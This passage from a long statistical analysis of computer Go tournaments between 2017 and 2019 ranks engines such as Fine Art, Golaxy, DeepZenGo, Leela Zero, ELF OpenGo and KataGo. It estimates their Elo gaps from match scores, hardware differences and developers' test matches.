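Even if Fine Art was the strongest engine, with a 70% chance of beating either rival, it would lose at least two of its three games against them 22% of the time. At 80% this falls to 10%, and at 90% to 3%. The Ordos results are therefore good evidence that Fine Art wasn't much stronger than its rivals on the hardware it used there, but poor evidence that it was weaker.

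The results also don't show that each of the three engines was stronger than one rival and weaker than the other. DeepZenGo split its games with both CGI and Fine Art, as engines of similar strength often do. Even this comparison is uncertain, because DeepZenGo's settings changed between its losses on Wednesday and its games on Thursday. It played only two games against these opponents before the change and two after, too few to show whether the new settings mattered or DeepZenGo was just luckier.

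Adding the other tournaments of 2017 helps more.

| Date (2017) | Event and stage | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | UEC Cup, round 7 | Fine Art | DeepZenGo |
| 19 March | UEC Cup, final | Fine Art | DeepZenGo |
| 16 August | Ordos, round 2 | CGI | DeepZenGo |
| 16 August | Ordos, round 4 | CGI | Fine Art |
| 16 August | Ordos, round 5 | Fine Art | DeepZenGo |
| 17 August | Ordos, semi-final | DeepZenGo | Fine Art |
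| 17 August | Ordos, final | DeepZenGo | CGI |
| 9 December | AI Ryusei, preliminaries | Fine Art | DeepZenGo |
| 10 December | AI Ryusei, final | Fine Art | DeepZenGo |

Fine Art beat DeepZenGo five times out of six. If the two engines were equally strong, Fine Art would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so even this result falls short of the usual standard of proof. But Fine Art also did much better against top humans, so it probably led the engines that entered in 2017.

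CGI is harder to rank. It split two games with DeepZenGo at Ordos and won its only game against Fine Art. It also finished second to Zen at the Olympiad, but no score is given. CGI could have been slightly stronger or clearly weaker than DeepZenGo in August, and no later result that year settles the question, because CGI did not enter AI Ryusei.

Kong Jie, a former world champion, apparently rated CGI highly. *DeepZenGo wins all-AI go competition* (Okun, 2017) reports that Kong played DeepZenGo the day after the final, chose CGI over Fine Art as an assistant, and lost. The loss is weak evidence against CGI, since it isn't clear how often Kong followed its advice.

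The order in which the engines reached professional level is a little clearer than their order of strength. Fine Art first showed professional strength in fast games in November 2016, and DeepZenGo first showed it in slow games in March 2017. CGI was probably third. It beat a professional twice in July 2017, and in August it won two games out of three against engines that had already shown professional strength. This evidence is indirect and comes from very few games, and CGI may have been that strong some months before it played games that could show it.

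In the Ordos thread, a user called Cyan wrote that Xing Tian, a rumoured rival engine from China, was another name for Fine Art. If so, what seemed to be several companies entering the field at once was partly one company testing under different names.

### AI Ryusei

The last big event of the year was the first AI Ryusei, held in Tokyo on 9 and 10 December. *AI RYUSEI Tournament 2017, December 9-10* (2017) lists 20 registered engines. Power counted 17 that took part and computer-go.info gives 18, a difference of one that GNU Go would again explain. As in the UEC Cup, there were seven preliminary rounds and then a knockout. Each engine had 30 minutes per game, with no overtime.

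Fine Art beat DeepZenGo in the preliminaries in 165 moves. At move 74 DeepZenGo still estimated its chance of winning at 56%, but Fine Art then attacked a large group and killed it. The forum user johnsmith later ran Zen on the position for longer, and it found a move that seemed to save the group. If that move works, more thinking time or faster hardware might have changed the result.

Fine Art lost one preliminary game, to Maru, an engine it had beaten decisively in March. The event used Japanese rules, under which a player loses points by filling in their own territory. Fine Art kept doing so at the end of the game and lost its lead, apparently because it had learned under Chinese rules, where such moves don't lose points. Uberdude remarked that Fine Art, which could beat top professionals, was worse than a beginner at passing.

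Fine Art still won the tournament, beating AQ in the semi-final and DeepZenGo in the final, where DeepZenGo resigned after 248 moves. Tianrang, which had lost to DeepZenGo in the other semi-final, beat AQ for third place, according to the results published by Igo & Shogi Channel.

It is impossible to say how much of Fine Art's success was due to its hardware. A 5–1 score corresponds to a lead of about 280 Elo. If doubling the speed adds 200 Elo, as Tian and colleagues found for ELF OpenGo, a machine three times as fast as DeepZenGo's would be more than enough to explain the whole lead. One forum user doubted that the DeepZenGo team could match Tencent's resources. Fine Art with its hardware was probably the strongest entrant, but DeepZenGo might have been just as good on an equal machine.

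### The older engines

Crazy Stone had won four of the first eight UEC Cups, including the one in 2015. In 2016 it came second in the preliminaries but didn't reach the final. In March 2017 it lost to Fine Art, which killed one of its groups so early that Uberdude considered the game almost over. Crazy Stone didn't enter Ordos or AI Ryusei.

Crazy Stone already had a neural network by March 2016, but competing engines were improving faster. It was also largely the work of one person, while Tencent had 13 people working on Fine Art.

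Facebook's DarkForest came second in the 2016 UEC Cup but then fell away because, according to Okun, the company was no longer actively working on it by September 2017. It is unclear whether DarkForest played in the 2017 UEC Cup. Yang (2017), in *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go*, lists it among the entrants, but none of the games Uberdude described involved it. Facebook returned in 2018 with a new engine, ELF OpenGo.

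DolBaram's decline is the easiest to follow because it kept entering tournaments. It was runner-up in the 2015 UEC Cup and won a nine-engine tournament in Beijing that November. In the 2016 UEC Cup it lost to CGI and Ray on the first day. At Ordos it still won three of its five preliminary games. In the quarter-final against DeepZenGo, it took all four corners, but then ignored a direct threat and let a dead group come back to life.

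At AI Ryusei, DolBaram finished fifteenth and last in the knockout, losing to QinoaIgo, nlp and Mayoigo, three Japanese engines that had never ranked near the top. The result is hard to accept as a measure of its strength only four months after Ordos. A technical fault or a withdrawal seems a more likely explanation, and the published bracket doesn't distinguish lost games from forfeits.

Aya fell less far, finishing seventh at AI Ryusei, three places lower than after the first day of the 2016 UEC Cup. The engines ahead of it included Fine Art, Tianrang and Abacus, none of which had been in the top eight after that first day. Zen was the only one of the old leaders that kept up, with a new value network, much better hardware and a company paying for both.

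## Which engine led in the tournaments of 2018 and 2019

Fine Art won AI Ryusei, the last big tournament of 2017, and reached three more big finals by the end of 2019. It won two and lost the other to PhoenixGo, built by a separate team at Tencent. Golaxy, which launched in April 2018, missed the tournament PhoenixGo won but finished first or second in the other five in this table.

| Date | Event | First | Second | Next |
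|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–28 April 2018 | World AI Go Tournament, Fuzhou | PhoenixGo | Fine Art | Leela Zero, TSGo |
| June–July 2018 | Tencent World AI Go Competition | Fine Art | Golaxy | AQ and ELF OpenGo (semi-finalists) |
| 13–15 August 2018 | World AI Go Open, Nanning | Golaxy | AQ | Octopus, ELF OpenGo |
| 15–16 December 2018 | AI Ryusei, Tokyo | Golaxy | Rn | LeYouAI, Natsukaze |
| 21–25 August 2019 | World AI Go Open, Rizhao | Fine Art | Golaxy | HanDol, Leela Zero |
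| 14–15 December 2019 | UEC Cup, Tokyo | Golaxy | AQZ | |

### Fuzhou, April 2018

Eight engines played in Fuzhou, and users posted the results round by round in the forum thread *A good chance to see LZ vs FineArt* (2018). Golaxy did not play in the tournament, but it beat Ke Jie in the city on the first day. China Daily's *Ke Jie defeated by domestic AI Go program* (2018) counts this as Ke's second defeat by an engine in an open contest.

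The first day had five rounds, with 30 minutes a side.

| Engine | Score | Lost to |
|---|---|---|
| Fine Art | 5–0 | None |
| PhoenixGo | 4–1 | Fine Art |
| Leela Zero | 3–2 | Fine Art, PhoenixGo |
| TSGo | 3–2 | PhoenixGo, Fine Art |
| DolBaram | 2–3 | Leela Zero, PhoenixGo, Fine Art |
| Baduki | 2–3 | Fine Art, TSGo, PhoenixGo |
| HEROZ Kishin | 1–4 | DolBaram, TSGo, Baduki, Leela Zero |
| GoLois | 0–5 | Everyone it played |

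No engine lost to one that finished below it, so the order looked unusually clear. Some games were close, though. PhoenixGo beat TSGo, a Chinese entry based on AQ, by half a point.

On the second day, PhoenixGo beat Leela Zero and Fine Art beat TSGo in the semi-finals. PhoenixGo then won the first two games of the final, which a forum user said had to last exactly three games. The same user gave the score between the two finalists as 2–2 and linked to four game records, but one of these dates from 27 April, the day Fine Art beat PhoenixGo in the preliminaries. PhoenixGo therefore won the final 2–1, and Fine Art won the third game after the title was decided.

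The two engines split their four games evenly, which is no evidence that either was stronger. If Fine Art had a 70% chance of winning each game, it would lose a three-game final 22% of the time. Uberdude (2018), in *Another Go AI Opensourced*, recalled thinking before the tournament that Fine Art was a bit stronger. The professional Andy Liu had thought so too, and Fine Art had been giving professionals larger handicaps.

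PhoenixGo also had an impressive record on the Fox server. TechNode (2018) reports that engineers who worked on machine translation for Tencent's messaging app WeChat trained it on spare server capacity. It began playing on Fox in January 2018 under the name BensonDarr, and in April it won 200 games in a row. The streak is hard to interpret without knowing the opponents, but it makes the Fuzhou win less surprising.

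The two engines might have settled the matter in Tencent's own competition two months later, but PhoenixGo was not among the entrants.

### The Tencent competition, June and July 2018

*Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition will be held in June* (Yamashita, 2018) lists four engines from China, three from Japan, two from South Korea, and one each from Belgium and the United States. The eleven engines played seven preliminary rounds on 23 and 24 June for eight places in the second stage. The record of Fine Art's game against Leela Zero gives the time limit as 40 minutes and then ten periods of 30 seconds, with Chinese rules and a komi of 7.5.

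The official scores in Yamashita's table add up to 42 wins. Eleven engines can play only five games a round, or 35 in seven rounds. The other seven wins were byes, free points for an engine that had no opponent. The results imply that every engine outside the top four received one bye.

| Place | Engine | Official score | Score without byes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine Art | 7–0 | 7–0 |
| 2 | Leela Zero | 6–1 | 6–1 |
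| 3 | ELF OpenGo | 4–3 | 4–3 |
| 4 | Golaxy | 4–3 | 4–3 |
| 5 | AQ | 4–3 | 3–3 |
| 6 | Octopus | 4–3 | 3–3 |
| 7 | Northern Lights | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| 8 | Baduki | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| 9 | DolBaram | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| 10 | Raynz | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| 11 | Aya | 2–5 | 1–5 |

Fine Art beat ELF OpenGo in fewer than 100 moves. Leela Zero did surprisingly well, playing all seven other qualifiers and losing only to Fine Art. Golaxy lost to the three engines that finished above it and beat every other engine it played.

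Leela Zero played with an unofficial network that had 40 blocks of layers instead of the usual 15, according to the user Amtiskaw in *Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition*, a thread that Bonobo started. Another user, jokkebk, checked the games with a regular network and found that Leela Zero had won several from positions that network rated as lost.

Leela Zero may also have had better hardware than most of the field. After the preliminaries, Ingo Althöfer, a regular on the mailing list where Yamashita posted the results, asked whether there was a real gap between the top two and the rest. Kyle Biedermann replied that Leela Zero was using six graphics cards and ELF OpenGo only one, and passed on a rumour that Fine Art's network had 80 blocks. Leela Zero's network was twice as deep as ELF OpenGo's, so each playout took about twice as long. If Biedermann was right about the cards, Leela Zero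 could still search about three times as many positions. If each doubling of playouts adds 200 Elo, tripling them adds a little over 300, which is more than enough to account for Leela Zero finishing higher.

It was also unclear which version of ELF OpenGo played at this event. Facebook had released its network in May, and people could run it inside Leela Zero's search program. Uberdude expected Facebook's own program to be noticeably stronger than that combination, and later wrote that the entrant was apparently the version Fox had been running on its server. A well-equipped entry from Facebook might have done better.

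#### The online round-robin

In July the eight qualifiers played each other twice on Fox, once with each colour, to decide the last four. Fine Art won both its games against Leela Zero. It lost one to Golaxy, a short game in which it seemed to misread a ladder. Uberdude had not known Fine Art had this weakness, which is better documented in ELF OpenGo.

Leela Zero lost to ELF OpenGo, which it had beaten in June, after a strange mistake in the ko that decided the game. In a ko, the two players could recapture single stones forever if the rules allowed it. A player who wants to retake must first play elsewhere, ideally making a threat that the opponent has to answer. Leela Zero played its threat one point to the left of the move that would have worked.

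That move looks like a misclick, though an engine can also blunder by itself. Uberdude at first ruled out a misclick, believing that the programs exchanged moves automatically, but later reported that they did not and that some misclicks had occurred during the competition.

AQ reached the last four ahead of Leela Zero. The two apparently won one game each in this stage, and AQ's author said he had tripled his computing power against Leela Zero. If AQ gained as much from speed as ELF OpenGo did, tripling its playouts would raise its win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 86%. AQ may have run the same program when it lost to Leela Zero in June and when it beat Leela Zero in July, but it was not equally strong both times.

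Leela Zero went from second place to elimination in about a month. A misclick, a rival's new hardware and luck could each have contributed, so its elimination is poor evidence that four engines were stronger.

#### The semi-finals and final

Fine Art beat AQ 3–0, and Golaxy beat ELF OpenGo 3–2. ELF OpenGo had beaten Golaxy in the preliminaries, so each won three of their six games.

A human adjudicator had to stop one game between Golaxy and ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo kept playing as if a dead group of its stones were alive. The Golaxy stones surrounding the group were safe because of a rare standoff involving two kos, which ELF OpenGo did not evaluate correctly.

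Fine Art then won the final against Golaxy 7–0. Most finals in this record are too short for even a clean sweep to show which engine was stronger, but this one was long enough. Against an equal opponent, an engine would have only a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven games.

Tencent built the winner, Fine Art, and also owned the server and hosted the competition. Nobody outside the company seems to have known what machine Fine Art ran on, so the 7–0 result is convincing evidence of its strength on Tencent's hardware but much weaker evidence of the strength of the program itself. Golaxy had beaten Fine Art in a game only weeks before, which suggests that the final score somewhat overstated Fine Art's strength.

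### Nanning and Tokyo without Fine Art

The second World AI Go Open took place in Nanning, in southern China, from 13 to 15 August 2018. Fine Art did not play. Uberdude (2018), in *2nd World AI Open Tournament*, also noted that the developer who had trained Leela Zero's 40-block network was absent, and mentioned a breakaway group called "Super Leela".

Golaxy met AQ in the final. Golaxy won the first and third games by resignation as White, and AQ won the second by half a point, also as White. Golaxy killed a large group as Black in the fourth game to lead 3–1. Uberdude thought the match was best of seven, in which case Golaxy needed one more win. Golaxy won the title, and *Golaxy Brief Introduction* gives the prize as 450,000 yuan, more than twice the 200,000 it had received for second place in the Tencent competition.

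A 3–1 lead is weak evidence that one engine is stronger, since even between equal players, one would have a lead at least that large after four games five times out of eight. But Golaxy had also beaten AQ in June. AQ had clearly become a serious rival, and Uberdude thought it was getting stronger. Octopus beat ELF OpenGo in the match for third place, after losing to it in the Tencent preliminaries.

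Golaxy's win at AI Ryusei that December is less informative because none of the other engines that had reached the last four at Fuzhou, in the Tencent competition or in Nanning took part. Yamashita (2018) reports in *AI Ryusei 2018 result* that 14 engines played seven preliminary rounds and the top six then played each other once.

Golaxy finished second in the preliminaries, behind the Japanese engine Rn. The official results from Igo & Shogi Channel show that Golaxy moved ahead of Rn in the final league, where the two met in the last round. LeYouAI, another Chinese engine, came third, and Yamashita's Natsukaze came fourth.

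Rn used Leela Zero's network, which was trained with a different komi from the one used at this event. Rn's developer, Kensuke Matsuzaki, compensated by also having the engine play positions out to the end with fast moves, as older engines did. Golaxy's developers had trained it for several komi settings, so it probably had less trouble with Japanese conditions than most engines trained on Chinese rules.

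### Fuzhou again, April 2019

The following spring, Golaxy played in a smaller engine tournament in Fuzhou, held alongside the Go Seigen Cup, a women's world championship. Leela Zero beat it in an early round. According to users of the forum thread *LZ's progression*, Leela Zero then lost both games to Golaxy in the semi-finals. In the second game, each side was trying to capture the other's large group first, and Leela Zero lost the race.

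Golaxy played Baduki in the final, which Baduki had reached after a dispute over its game against YXT, an engine from the Chinese Go company Yike. As users of *Go Seigen Cup World Women's Championship* understood the rules, engines lost as soon as their main time ran out, and human operators copied their moves onto a real board. Baduki was losing heavily but allegedly kept making moves until YXT ran out of time. YXT's operator, short of time, also allegedly passed instead of playing the engine's move.

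Uberdude thought that ignoring the engine's move would be the worse offence, and suggested entering GNU Go at one second a move to make developers take clocks and endings seriously. Another user, ez4u, argued that engines should always exchange moves directly. The same point applies to the Tencent competition, where Baduki had finished eighth in the preliminaries. Reaching a final partly because of the clock is weak evidence that it had caught up.

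### Rizhao, August 2019

The third World AI Go Open had the broadest field of the Chinese events that year. Power lists 14 programs: eight from China, two from South Korea, and one each from Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Belgium. Each engine had an hour and then ten periods of 40 seconds, according to *2019 China Securities Cup World AI Open* (Uberdude, 2019). These time limits were longer than those at Fuzhou in 2018 or in the Tencent preliminaries.

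Fine Art beat Golaxy 4–1 in the final. The International Go Federation gives the score as "two games to three", but this must be a mistake, because the game database Go4Go has all five games and Golaxy won only the fourth.

| Game | Date | Black | White | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 August | Golaxy | Fine Art | Fine Art |
| 2 | 24 August | Fine Art | Golaxy | Fine Art |
| 3 | 24 August | Golaxy | Fine Art | Fine Art |
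| 4 | 25 August | Fine Art | Golaxy | Golaxy |
| 5 | 25 August | Golaxy | Fine Art | Fine Art |

Fine Art played White in three of the five games, which may have helped a little. White won four of these five games and three of the four reported games of the Nanning final. Nine games are too few to establish an advantage, but the results fit the evidence from ELF OpenGo's self-play that a komi of 7.5 favours White in games between very strong engines.

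Users of Uberdude's thread tried to follow the long, complicated second game with Leela Zero, whose estimate of the winning chances jumped by more than 20 percentage points within a few moves near the end. One user, Bill Spight, doubted that engines evaluate endgames well. Uberdude replied that the estimates came from tiny searches, some under 100 playouts, and gave them little weight. Uberdude considered Golaxy generally stronger than Leela Zero, but did not know how many playouts either engine had at Rizhao.

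HanDol came third and Leela Zero fourth. HanDol had beaten five leading South Korean professionals in its series the previous winter, so its third place is strong indirect evidence of how good the two finalists were. Lee notes that HanDol still fell somewhat short against Fine Art, even after two major upgrades.

Globis-AQZ, the successor to AQ, was third after the first stage but dropped to fifth in the knockout, disappointing the high hopes for it in Japan.

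AQZ did better in Tokyo that December, when the UEC Cup returned after a break of nearly three years. Wikipedia lists it as runner-up to Golaxy. AQZ may have improved in the four months since Rizhao, but a weaker field probably helped too, since Fine Art most likely did not enter.

### Fine Art and Golaxy ahead of a changing field

Fine Art won four of the six big tournaments it is known to have entered between March 2017 and August 2019. It lost the other two in short matches, a single-game semi-final at Ordos and a three-game final at Fuzhou. It won every longer match, by 3–0, 7–0 and 4–1. Luck matters less in a longer match, so these are the results we would expect from the strongest engine.

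Fine Art's lead over Golaxy is the best-supported ranking from these tournaments. The two engines played ten games during the Tencent competition and five in the Rizhao final. Fine Art won at least 12 of the 15, counting both of its round-robin games against Golaxy as losses. An engine of equal strength would do that well less than 2% of the time. Because the games span more than a year and both programs changed during that time, the result supports a steady lead on the hardware each side brought. It doesn't show how the engines would have compared on identical machines.

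Golaxy was probably the second-best engine from the middle of 2018, judging more by its consistency than by big scores. It won all three events in the table that Fine Art missed or probably missed, and lost both finals it played against Fine Art. But it was level with ELF OpenGo in their six known games, and Leela Zero beat it in both 2018 and 2019. If Golaxy and three rivals had been equally strong at the Tencent competition, Nanning and Rizhao, there would have been about a 1 in 16 chance of the same engine finishing ahead of the other three at all three events. PhoenixGo might have challenged Golaxy if it had kept entering tournaments.

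The results don't support any fixed order behind these two. In the Tencent preliminaries AQ beat ELF OpenGo, ELF OpenGo beat Golaxy, and Golaxy beat AQ. Three equal engines that play each other once produce a circle like this one time in four, so we needn't assume that their styles interacted in some special way. ELF OpenGo then exchanged wins with both Leela Zero and Octopus. HanDol appears among the leaders only at Rizhao, so its third place there can't be compared with its form at any other event.

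Changes in networks and hardware make the order even less certain. Leela Zero's network changed before the Tencent competition, and AQ's author added computing power during it. A rating for either engine based on all its 2018 games would average setups that differed in strength by hundreds of Elo points.

### When open engines reached the top places

DarkForest, which is now open source, came second in the UEC Cup in March 2016. But it then lost to a professional even with a three-stone handicap, so its placing mainly reflected the weakness of the field. AQ reached the semifinals of AI Ryusei in December 2017, then lost both remaining games.

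An open engine placed high in a strong field in April 2018, when Leela Zero came third at Fuzhou behind two engines from Tencent. The winner, PhoenixGo, was closed at the time, but by 14 May Tencent had released its code and a trained network that ran on a single graphics card. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) advertise the Fuzhou title on the *PhoenixGo* page where they published the code. Facebook had released ELF OpenGo on 2 May, as Tian and Zitnick announced.

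By June, open engines held second, third and fifth places in the Tencent preliminaries, but none of them won a big event in these two years. AQ came closest, finishing second in Nanning. Companies with closed engines therefore stayed ahead in tournaments, perhaps partly because they had bigger machines.

### DeepZenGo and KataGo

DeepZenGo, the strongest Japanese engine of 2017, is missing from all of these results. Its last high placing was second at AI Ryusei in December 2017, as Power reported. It had played three games against leading professionals at the World Go Championship in 2017, but the March 2018 event had no computer entrant, according to CWI's *World Go Championship 2018*. An early entry list for Fuzhou named DeepZenGo, CGI and Tianrang, but none of the three played.

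DeepZenGo thus stopped competing before the new engines could overtake it in a tournament. It might not have kept up with them. Uberdude mentioned during the Fuzhou event that DolBaram had recently beaten DeepZenGo, and DolBaram won only two of its five games at Fuzhou. But a single loss is weak evidence, especially since DeepZenGo had beaten DolBaram at Ordos the previous summer.

KataGo does not appear in any of these results either. It was not on the entry list for AI Ryusei 2018, and Rizhao had no American entrant. The evidence for its strength comes from its developer's own tests, such as the comparison with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo in *Updates and a New Run*, on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm that supported the project. KataGo was slightly ahead of ELF OpenGo in 2019 with the same number of playouts, so it could well have competed for one of the places behind Fine Art and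 Golaxy that year.

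## How large the gaps between the engines were

Fine Art was probably the strongest of the engines that entered tournaments in 2018 and 2019, with Golaxy second, but the size of Fine Art's lead is harder to determine. The gap between two engines can be measured by the difference in their Elo ratings on one date, or by how many months apart they reached the same standard.

The rate of progress links the two measures. An engine that gains r points a month needs D / r months to reach the present strength of a rival D points ahead, and r can vary a great deal. By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo gained 1,119 points in the ten months between the Lee Sedol match and Master's online games, or about 115 a month. It gained 327 in the nine months before DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, or about 35 a month. Making up 300 points would take less than three months at the faster rate and almost nine at the slower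 one.

An engine can be far behind another in Elo but only a few months behind in time. Leela Zero was about 700 points behind ELF OpenGo in April 2018 but seems to have caught up by late June. KataGo did not reach ELF OpenGo's level until June 2019, about 14 months after ELF OpenGo had started beating professionals, yet the two were then only about 80 points apart.

### The finals in Elo

Most matches between the leading engines were too short to measure a gap. The ranges below come from the Clopper-Pearson method used earlier. If a range includes zero, either engine could have been stronger.

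| Match | Score | Elo lead implied by the score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art v DeepZenGo, all games in 2017 | 5–1 | 280 | −100 to +950 |
| PhoenixGo v Fine Art, final, April 2018 | 2–1 | 120 | −390 to +830 |
| Golaxy v ELF OpenGo, semi-final, July 2018 | 3–2 | 70 | −310 to +500 |
| Fine Art v Golaxy, final, July 2018 | 7–0 | No finite value | At least +64 |
| Golaxy v AQ, final, August 2018 | 4–1 | 241 | −160 to +920 |
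| Fine Art v Golaxy, final, August 2019 | 4–1 | 241 | −160 to +920 |

The score for the Nanning final in August 2018 includes a fifth game, which Go4Go lists under the wrong tournament name. Golaxy won it.

Only Fine Art's 7–0 win over Golaxy rules out an equal match, and even that result is consistent with a wide range of leads. An engine 200 points ahead would win all seven games about 15% of the time, and one 400 points ahead would do so about half the time. The lower bound is also sensitive to the result of a single game. Fine Art won the third game by half a point, and if it had lost, the bound would have fallen from +64 to −55. However, an engine's winning margin is poor evidence of how close a game was.

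The 4–1 score a year later doesn't show that Golaxy was catching up. With a steady lead of 300 points, Fine Art would win 7–0 about one time in three, and one loss in five games would not be surprising. Fine Art won at least 12 of the 15 games between the two engines, which gives a lead of about 240 points, with a range from +13 to +540. The lower end of that range is below the bound from the 7–0 final alone because that final was Fine Art's best run.

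Even a longer winning streak is weak evidence of the gap between two engines if it is spread over many opponents. China Daily reported that Fine Art won all 11 of its games at the UEC Cup in March 2017. That record puts it at least 160 points above its average opponent. But nine of those games mostly measured how weak the rest of the field was. Fine Art played the runner-up, DeepZenGo, only twice, and two wins are compatible with Fine Art being 290 points weaker than DeepZenGo.

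### ELF OpenGo against Leela Zero

Developers who could download a rival engine didn't have to wait for a tournament to play against it. They could run hundreds of games on their own machines and control the conditions, though they might set them up incorrectly.

When Facebook released ELF OpenGo on 2 May 2018, it reported a 200–0 win over Leela Zero. Tian and Zitnick withdrew that score the next day, after Leela Zero's developers pointed out that a flaw in the set-up had given Leela Zero less time than intended. Facebook reran the match with 50 seconds a move for each side, and ELF OpenGo won 198–2.

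It also played a much longer match on 3 May. PyTorch's *Releases*, the page where Facebook published the game records, gives the details:

- ELF OpenGo ran on one V100 graphics card, with the same search settings as in most of its games against professionals.
- Leela Zero had 50 seconds a move on the same type of card, and Facebook fully tuned its program for that card.
- Neither engine searched during its opponent's turn.
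- ELF OpenGo won 980 games and Leela Zero won 18. Two more games froze while Leela Zero was tuning itself, and Facebook left them out.

The result implies a lead of 694 Elo points, with a range of about 610 to 790. Counting the two frozen games as wins for Leela Zero would lower the estimate only to 676. The estimate is far more precise than any from a tournament final, although its precision depends almost entirely on the 18 losses.

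The timing error mattered little to the conclusion. An engine that wins 98.2% of its games, as ELF OpenGo did in the long match, would win 200 in a row about 3% of the time. But nobody could have detected the error from the 200 games alone. They gave a lower bound of about 690 points under conditions nobody had meant to test, and playing another thousand games the same way would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

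Uberdude, in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, describes how someone converted ELF OpenGo's network to run in Leela Zero's program. The converted network lost so heavily that volunteers cancelled the match and blamed the conversion.

Equal time also gave the two programs different numbers of playouts. Leela Zero's network had 15 blocks of layers with 192 channels each, and ELF OpenGo's had 20 blocks with 224. Wu estimates the computing needed to examine a position as the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, which means Leela Zero's network needed about 55% as much per position as ELF OpenGo's. If the two programs were equally efficient, Leela Zero searched nearly twice as many positions and still lost, so the gap at equal playouts would have been larger.

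Facebook chose Leela Zero because it was easy to download and probably the strongest open engine. Uberdude thought at the time that Fine Art and perhaps PhoenixGo were stronger, with the retired AlphaGo presumably still the strongest of all. The 700 points should therefore not be treated as the gap between the best engine and the second best.

### Leela Zero in June 2018

Seven weeks later, Leela Zero beat ELF OpenGo in the Tencent preliminaries and finished 6–1, while ELF OpenGo finished 4–3. If the gap had still been 694 points, Leela Zero would have had a 1.8% chance of winning their game.

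One game can't show which of two engines is stronger, but this one was just enough to reject April's 694-point gap at the usual 2.5% cut-off. The July rematch, which ELF OpenGo won after a strange ko threat by Leela Zero, weakened that evidence. An engine 694 points behind would win at least one game out of two 3.6% of the time, which is above the cut-off.

The rest of the tournament makes a 700-point gap much harder to believe. According to the results in Bonobo's thread, both engines played Fine Art, Golaxy, AQ, Octopus and Baduki. Leela Zero beat four of them and ELF OpenGo beat three, the same ones except AQ. Engines 700 points apart would rarely do so similarly against the same opponents, unless most of those opponents were much weaker or much stronger than both. One extra win in five games is no evidence that Leela Zero was ahead, however.

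The Leela Zero that entered the tournament was really a different engine, because it used an unofficial 40-block network that its developer had trained on a mixture of Leela Zero's and ELF OpenGo's games. A user of the *Leela Zero progress thread*, on an online Go server's forum, judged this kind of network to be as strong as an updated version of ELF OpenGo, but only half as fast as a 20-block network. Leela Zero also reportedly had enough extra hardware to gain about 300 points.

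These two changes could more than account for the result. A network as good as ELF OpenGo's would close the 700-point gap, and the hardware would then give Leela Zero an 86% chance of winning each game. That would be a swing of 1,000 points in under two months, about a third of it from hardware. This estimate is very rough because it relies on an informal judgement of the network and a second-hand report of the machines.

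Leela Zero's official network had not caught up with ELF OpenGo. The same thread quotes a 20-game match in which an updated ELF OpenGo network beat official network 160 by 18–2. Network 160 was newer than network 150, which one user had used to check the June games. Each side had five minutes a game on one GTX 1080, an ordinary gaming card. The score implies a lead of about 380 rating points, with a range from +130 to +760. Another user warned that 20 games are often too few to show the true difference. Here they are enough to show which network was stronger, but not by how much.

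In the middle of 2018, the gap between Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo depended on the version of Leela Zero. The official network available for download was probably several hundred rating points weaker than ELF OpenGo, while the tournament version was at least competitive with it.

### KataGo's test matches

KataGo's lead is the most carefully measured in this record. Its network came from a 19-day training run in June 2019. Wu tested it against ELF OpenGo's final network in three 400-game matches, with both engines running on a single V100.

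| Search allowed | KataGo's wins out of 400 | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 playouts a move for each engine | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
| 9 seconds a move; ELF OpenGo evaluates 16 positions at once | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds a move; ELF OpenGo evaluates 32 positions at once | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

In the second match, ELF OpenGo searched 16,000 playouts a move, ten times as many as in the first. In the third, it evaluated more positions at once, which made it faster, so Wu shortened KataGo's time accordingly.

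The three results are close enough to combine. KataGo won 739 of the 1,200 games, a lead of 82 Elo points with a margin of error of about 21. It was therefore stronger than ELF OpenGo under all three conditions, but only moderately. An engine with this lead would lose a seven-game final about a quarter of the time.

Tian and colleagues report that Facebook's final network was 150 points stronger than its network of April 2018. This figure is uncertain, because they also report a 60% win rate against the earlier network at the end of training, which implies a gain of only 70 points. They chose the final network from slightly earlier in the run, which may explain part of the difference. KataGo was 82 points stronger than the final network, which puts it between 150 and 230 points above the engine of April 2018. This gain took 14 months, so the best open engines improved much more slowly after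 April 2018 than Leela Zero did while it was catching up.

Wu also compared KataGo and ELF OpenGo with Leela Zero in about 21,000 games at 1,600 playouts a move, using about every fifth Leela Zero network from number 30 to number 225. To set up a scale of strength, Wu first had Leela Zero networks play each other, with about 45 games for each pair fewer than 35 versions apart. KataGo and ELF OpenGo then played opponents from across that scale. Close matchups reveal more about an engine's strength, so Wu favored them by choosing opponents in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current estimate of the chance of winning. This made a pairing with even odds about 13 times as likely as one with odds of 98 to 2.

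Leela Zero's own ratings, which came from matches between its successive networks, are a much less reliable guide. They put Leela Zero above 13,400 points, while AlphaGo Zero had 5,185 on DeepMind's scale. Users of the progress thread instead guessed that Leela Zero was near AlphaGo Master's strength, mainly by comparing how many training games the two projects had played.

Leela Zero had been 700 points behind ELF OpenGo, but in Wu's test its last several networks were well ahead at equal playouts. Its 40-block networks, however, took about twice as long per playout. Wu's timed matches were only against ELF OpenGo, so they don't show whether KataGo or late Leela Zero would have won on the same hardware with the same time limit.

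The engines differed much more in training compute than in strength. KataGo trained on about 27 V100 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo used 2,000 of them for nearly two weeks, or about 74 GPU-years. Wu estimates that KataGo was also at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero. That comparison is complicated because bugs slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's training, while games from ELF OpenGo's networks later sped it up, and Wu didn't count the compute used to generate those games.

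### Gaps in months

AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol is the natural starting point for measuring the gaps in months. It ended on 15 March 2016, when Lee resigned the final game after five hours, according to *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (Janjevic, 2016). Lee still thought that humans could challenge AlphaGo at that level.

The table lists the first demonstrations of professional-level play. The last column indicates whether the evidence shows that each engine reached that level later than the engine in the row above.

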